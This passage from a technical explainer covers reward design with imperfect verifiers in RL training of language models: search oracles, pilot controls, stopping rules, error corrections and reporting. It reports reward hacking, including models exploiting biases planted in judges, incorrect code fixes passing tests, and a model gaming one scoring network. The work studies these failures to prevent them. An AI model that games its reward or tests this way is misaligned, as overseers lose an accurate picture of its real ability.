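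In a larger game the search may cost as much as the training. If a failed run has to be repeated, the expected cost of getting one that works is

$$\frac{C + cN}{1 - p(N)}$$

where C is the cost of a run without the search, cN the cost of the search and p(N) the chance of failure. Take some made-up figures. A budget of 100 adds 1% to the cost of a run and fails half the time, 1,000 adds 10% and fails one time in ten, and 10,000 doubles the cost and fails one time in twenty. The expected costs are 2.02C, 1.22C and 2.11C, so the middle budget is best. The formula treats failures as bad luck. A biased search will fail again on the second attempt, and a failure that nobody notices costs more than a repeated run.

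Storing verdicts can make a large search budget practical. Searching each of tic-tac-toe's 5,478 legal positions once with 10,000 simulations takes about 55 million simulations, slightly fewer than running a fresh search at N = 1,000 each time a position comes up. But only verdicts from a large search are worth storing, because a wrong one is repeated whenever its position recurs. This turns a random error into a systematic one that the model can learn.

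### A short pilot with two controls

An oracle's effect depends on the model and the training settings as well as on its error rates, and a pilot tests all of these together. The team trains several copies of the base model for a short time with the oracle's rewards, several with outcome rewards, and several with random rewards that approve the same share of moves as the oracle. The oracle isn't worth using if it doesn't beat outcome rewards. If it doesn't beat random rewards, the model is learning nothing useful from its verdicts.

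The random control matters because training can raise scores without an informative reward. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) used a second language model as the verifier and rewarded responses to which it assigned high probability. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with eight different verifiers, one of which had random weights. When two language models compared responses to 805 prompts, the model trained with the random verifier still beat the base model in 55.8% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With the other verifiers, the figure ranged from about 59% to 70%.

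Without the control, the weakest real verifier would seem to deserve credit for a nine-point lead over an even split, when a verifier with no knowledge produced nearly six. The difference between those two verifiers is small enough to be chance, since each figure has a standard error of nearly two points. (A network with random weights is still a fixed function that may happen to favour, say, shorter responses, so rewards drawn afresh at random would be a cleaner control.)

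In each run, the team should track the model's play against a strong opponent, the reference solver's verdicts on a sample of moves, and the length and completeness of answers. The team should also run unrelated benchmarks before the first update and at every later check, because damage outside the game may appear while the training reward is still rising. It could stop a run if the model's game score or its average on those benchmarks is more than two standard errors below the base model's at two checks in a row.

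For the seven general benchmarks in the tic-tac-toe study, two standard errors is about 1.2 points, and the model trained with 100 simulations lost nearly 2.5 points. Requiring two bad checks in a row before stopping a run reduces false alarms. If harmless runs have ten checks each and the errors are independent, a rule that acts on one bad check will stop about one run in five. Every comparison uses the same base score, so that score should come from more attempts than the later ones.

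A high, steady training reward does not guarantee that training is going well. In one replication by Arunkumar and colleagues, the verifier that checked only the stated decision gave almost every explanation full marks. Yet one of the two models trained with it finished 0.094 below the model trained on exact rewards, about the same loss as padding caused.

Their software also includes simple guards against wasted runs. It confirms that the first update changes the model's weights, aborts if the model writes the same text for every output in a group, and stops after 25 identical groups in a row. Such checks are useful because an off-the-shelf GRPO library had earlier saved checkpoints that training hadn't changed, without any warning.

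A pilot that trains three copies of the model on each of three kinds of reward, with 25 updates per copy, takes 225 updates. The whole tic-tac-toe run took 100, so for a run that short it makes more sense to skip the pilot and train the controls in full. For a run of 2,000 updates, the pilot adds about 11%.

### What advance checks can predict

The best evidence for checking in advance comes from two unit-test audits that Arunkumar and colleagues cite. One is part of Zhang's experiment with weak tests for Python problems. Gupta and Joshi report that 16 sample programs per problem were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the undeserved rewards.

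The other audit, Shreshth Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), searched for incorrect fixes that would pass the tests. An attacker allowed to revise its attempts succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 18.4% when it had only one attempt. A check that tries only once will therefore miss many weaknesses. Repairs also need checking, because 61.9% of the new tests that language models wrote to fix these weaknesses rejected the correct fix.

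Both audits measured how much wrong output the tests accept, not how much harm it does. Zhang's audit correctly predicted the undeserved rewards, but training on them left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. The audit would therefore have been a poor reason to reject those tests.

The opposite mistake, passing a verifier that then does harm, is worse. Accuracy measured in advance is only a rough guide to whether a verifier will do harm. Gupta and Joshi report harm from maths judges with 81% accuracy or less and improvement from those with 92% or more. These thresholds come from *VerifyBench* (2025), by Yan and colleagues, which tests systems that judge an answer against a reference answer. They don't show whether a judge that scores 87% would help or harm.

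Those figures are also hard to transfer to another verifier. If half the test answers were right, an accuracy of 81% would correspond to a J of 0.62, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that a verifier with that J will improve a model. Either the errors followed a pattern that the model learned, or the judges were less accurate on the model's outputs than on the test. The second explanation is plausible because accuracy depends heavily on the test items. General language models were about 20 points less accurate on the harder items, and the best systems were about 8 points less accurate.

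Other comparisons also show that a verifier's accuracy is only loosely related to training results. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, xVerify, that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points when used as a source of rewards. In another study they cite, a neural network that scores reasoning steps had withstood an attack designed to fool it, but a model in training still learned to exploit it.

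A verifier's error rates can also change as the model improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested this by having language models judge solutions from models of varying strength in maths, factual questions and reasoning in ordinary language. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no answer key, and wrote out its reasoning before its verdict. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong solutions a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the solutions came from stronger models. J can't be higher than that share, so even if the judge never rejected a right solution, J would fall from 0.68 to 0.17.

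A judge that misses a larger share of a stronger model's errors can still give out fewer undeserved rewards, because the stronger model makes fewer errors. Suppose a weak model is wrong 70% of the time and the judge accepts 32% of its errors, while a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and the judge accepts 83%. Undeserved rewards then go to 22% of the weak model's outputs and 8% of the strong model's. But because most of the strong model's errors are rewarded, training can do little to remove them.

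That comparison is between different models, none of them in training. Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that the same shift happens in reference-based checkers during training, but their evidence from training runs involves other kinds of reward. In one run that used the model's own majority answer as the answer key, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 updates while the average reward kept rising. In another study, a weak judge applied a list of medical criteria, and the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

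A game search takes only the position and the move as input, so improvements in the model's writing don't affect its verdicts. Its error rates can still change, because a model that plays better reaches different positions and makes subtler mistakes. Repeating the 800-move check halfway through training, on the current model's games, would detect this.

A pilot can miss exploitation that begins late. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which models took between 68 and 478 updates to exploit biases planted in a judge. In two other experiments, the training reward and the true reward diverged at about updates 250 and 450. A 25-update pilot would have missed all of these, so the stopping rule has to apply for the whole run.

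Training settings can also change the result, even when the verifier stays the same. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model on citations with 15% random flips, and it ended with a true score of 0.678. Under an earlier recipe that didn't cap the size of the gradients, the score fell to 0.083 with the same kind of verifier. That recipe also used twice the learning rate and groups half the size, so the missing cap may not be the only cause.

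Checks before training are therefore more useful for rejecting an oracle than for approving one. If J is near or below zero in a common type of position, that is enough reason not to start training. A high J justifies a pilot run, followed by a longer run under the same monitoring if the pilot goes well.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the only available verifier is a poor one, a team can change how training uses its verdicts. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. Write ρ₀ for the false positive rate and ρ₁ for the false negative rate. The backward correction replaces each reward R̃, which is 0 or 1, with

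$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

The denominator, J, is 1 minus the two error rates. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, an accepted output gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct outputs then get an average reward of exactly 1 and wrong outputs exactly 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The rewards are noisier when J is small. With a false positive rate of 50% and a false negative rate of 40%, J is 0.1 and the two rewards become +5 and −5.

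The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, ρ₁. It weights the update for each output by ρ₁ if the verifier accepted the output and by ρ₁ − 1 if the verifier rejected it. In the same example, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. Right outputs get an average push of zero, and wrong outputs get an average push of −0.7, which is −J. Since the probabilities of all outputs sum to one, lowering the probability of wrong outputs raises the probability of right ones.

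Ordinary GRPO would cancel both the forward and backward corrections, so Cai and colleagues bypass its usual scaling for both. They also note that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected update in theory, which means the forward correction mainly replaces the group's average with a fixed baseline. This fits their finding that results hardly changed when the correction used a false negative rate that was too high or too low. With a fixed baseline, if the verifier rejects all eight answers in a group, training makes all of them less likely, whereas ordinary GRPO would not update on them.

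To estimate the false negative rate during training, they sent a random 10% of the answers rejected by the rule-based checker to TinyV, a small language model trained as a verifier. Each update used 1,024 answers. If the checker accepts 400 and rejects 624, TinyV checks about 62 of the rejected answers. If TinyV judges 10 of those correct, an estimated 100 answers were wrongly rejected, and the estimated false negative rate is 100 / (100 + 400), or 20%. They smoothed the estimate across updates with a running average.

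The table gives average percentage accuracy on six maths tests. "Appeals" means that rejected answers earned a reward if TinyV overturned the rejection, with training otherwise unchanged.

| Model | Base model | Checker alone | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
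| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the checker alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals without the correction made three of the four models worse, which is odd if TinyV was recovering correct answers. Perhaps it approved too many wrong ones, or most of the benefit came from the fixed yardstick. With eight attempts per problem, the full method beat the checker alone for two models and did slightly worse for the other two.

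The corrections helped much more in a test where the verifier's errors were more frequent and followed a pattern. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format, so J was 0.75 or 0.35. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, another case of a model getting worse despite a positive J. Training with the forward correction raised the score to 31.9%, and training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2%.

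Errors that depend on the question are harder to correct. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, even when they supplied the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi add that no one has tested either correction on false positives that a model can learn to trigger. A search oracle's errors vary from position to position, and this kind of rescaling can't help where J is zero or negative. Cai and colleagues give formulas for step rewards that weight each token by the sum of the corrected rewards for its own step and all later ones, but their main experiments use one verdict per answer.

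### Using step rewards only when every attempt fails

A different approach limits when the unreliable verifier has any influence. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, combined a trusted check on the final answer with a neural network that scores each reasoning step. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses the answer check alone. If every answer is wrong, so that ordinary GRPO would learn nothing, it uses the step scores. Each step is credited with its own score and those of all later steps:

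$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}$$

where r_{i,k} is the score of step k in answer i. Subtracting the average of these sums across the group and dividing by their standard deviation gives the advantage.

Groups of sampled answers often contain no right answer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, every sampled answer was wrong on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH training set, and this share fell only to 39.9% after one pass through the data.

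Agrawal and colleagues trained that model in several ways. The averages below come from their results on six maths tests.

| Rewards used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| Step scores combined into one reward per answer | 10.0% |
| The same, but only when every answer fails | 26.7% |
| Step-by-step credit on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate (step-by-step credit only when every answer fails) | 27.8% |

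Most of the improvement came from the restriction. With it, even the crude combined reward went from far below the answer check to slightly above it. The headline improvement of about 20% is an average of the relative gains on the six tests. In percentage points the gain is 3.0, and about two-thirds of it comes from a single test, AMC. For a seven-billion-parameter model the gain was 1.6 points.

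The unrestricted step scores did so badly because the model learned to write answers that one particular scoring network rated highly. On a set of hard problems, the model's answers averaged 0.51 on the network used in training and 0.03 on an independent one. VeriGate's answers averaged 0.20 and 0.14 on the same two networks. Even so, the two models solved about the same share of those problems, under 2%.

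In a board game, the final result would replace the answer check, and the search would evaluate moves only when every attempt from a position ended in a loss. With four attempts, that happens 13% of the time if the model loses 60% of its games and 81% of the time if it loses 95%, so the restriction protects a competent model much more than a weak one. It also means the verifier is used only on the problems where it's likely to be least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the step scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 and much less well on harder sets.

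### Falling back on outcome rewards

The simplest remedy for a doubtful oracle is to reward the game's outcome instead. In the tic-tac-toe study, training with the 1,000-simulation oracle worked only slightly better than outcome rewards, and training with the 100-simulation oracle worked far worse. So for a game of at most nine moves, a team that doubts its oracle loses very little by using outcome rewards.

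Training with only outcome rewards sacrifices more on longer tasks, because a single result gives less information about each move. A team with a long task and a doubtful oracle may do better to shorten the task, for example by starting games near the end, where results are more informative and a search is more accurate. A team using outcome rewards also needs the unrelated benchmarks and the stopping rule, because the customer-service model that got worse at telecom tasks was trained on outcome rewards alone.

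### What to report

Results on verifier error are hard to compare because researchers describe their verifiers differently. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol with six themes. The second column summarizes these themes, and the third applies them to a game search.

| Theme | What the protocol asks for | For a search oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Identity, version and settings, what it judges, and the separate grader used for evaluation | Simulation budget, selection rule, how the simulated games choose moves, and the rule for ties |
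| Verifier error | False positive and false negative rates, or J with an interval, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training; the pattern of errors; the share of invalid responses | Rates by type of position, and how often repeated searches agree |
| Training | A trusted reward recorded beside the training reward; final and best checkpoints; results for one and several attempts; variation between seeds | The reference solver's verdicts on a sample of moves throughout the run |
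| Evaluation | More than one model family; random-reward and format-reward baselines; tests newer than the model; results by category | Opponents of different strength |
| Rewards without an answer key | Accuracy of the rewards themselves, as well as of the substitute labels | Accuracy of the move verdicts, as well as of the estimated position values |
| Data and release | Checked reference labels; filtered training examples; published verdicts and code | Positions, verdicts and reference labels |

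The protocol also includes a warning against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, as a sign of healthy training. It doesn't explicitly require two kinds of measurement that a study of damage outside the training task needs: scores on unrelated tasks before and after training, and records of answer length and the share of answers that end properly.
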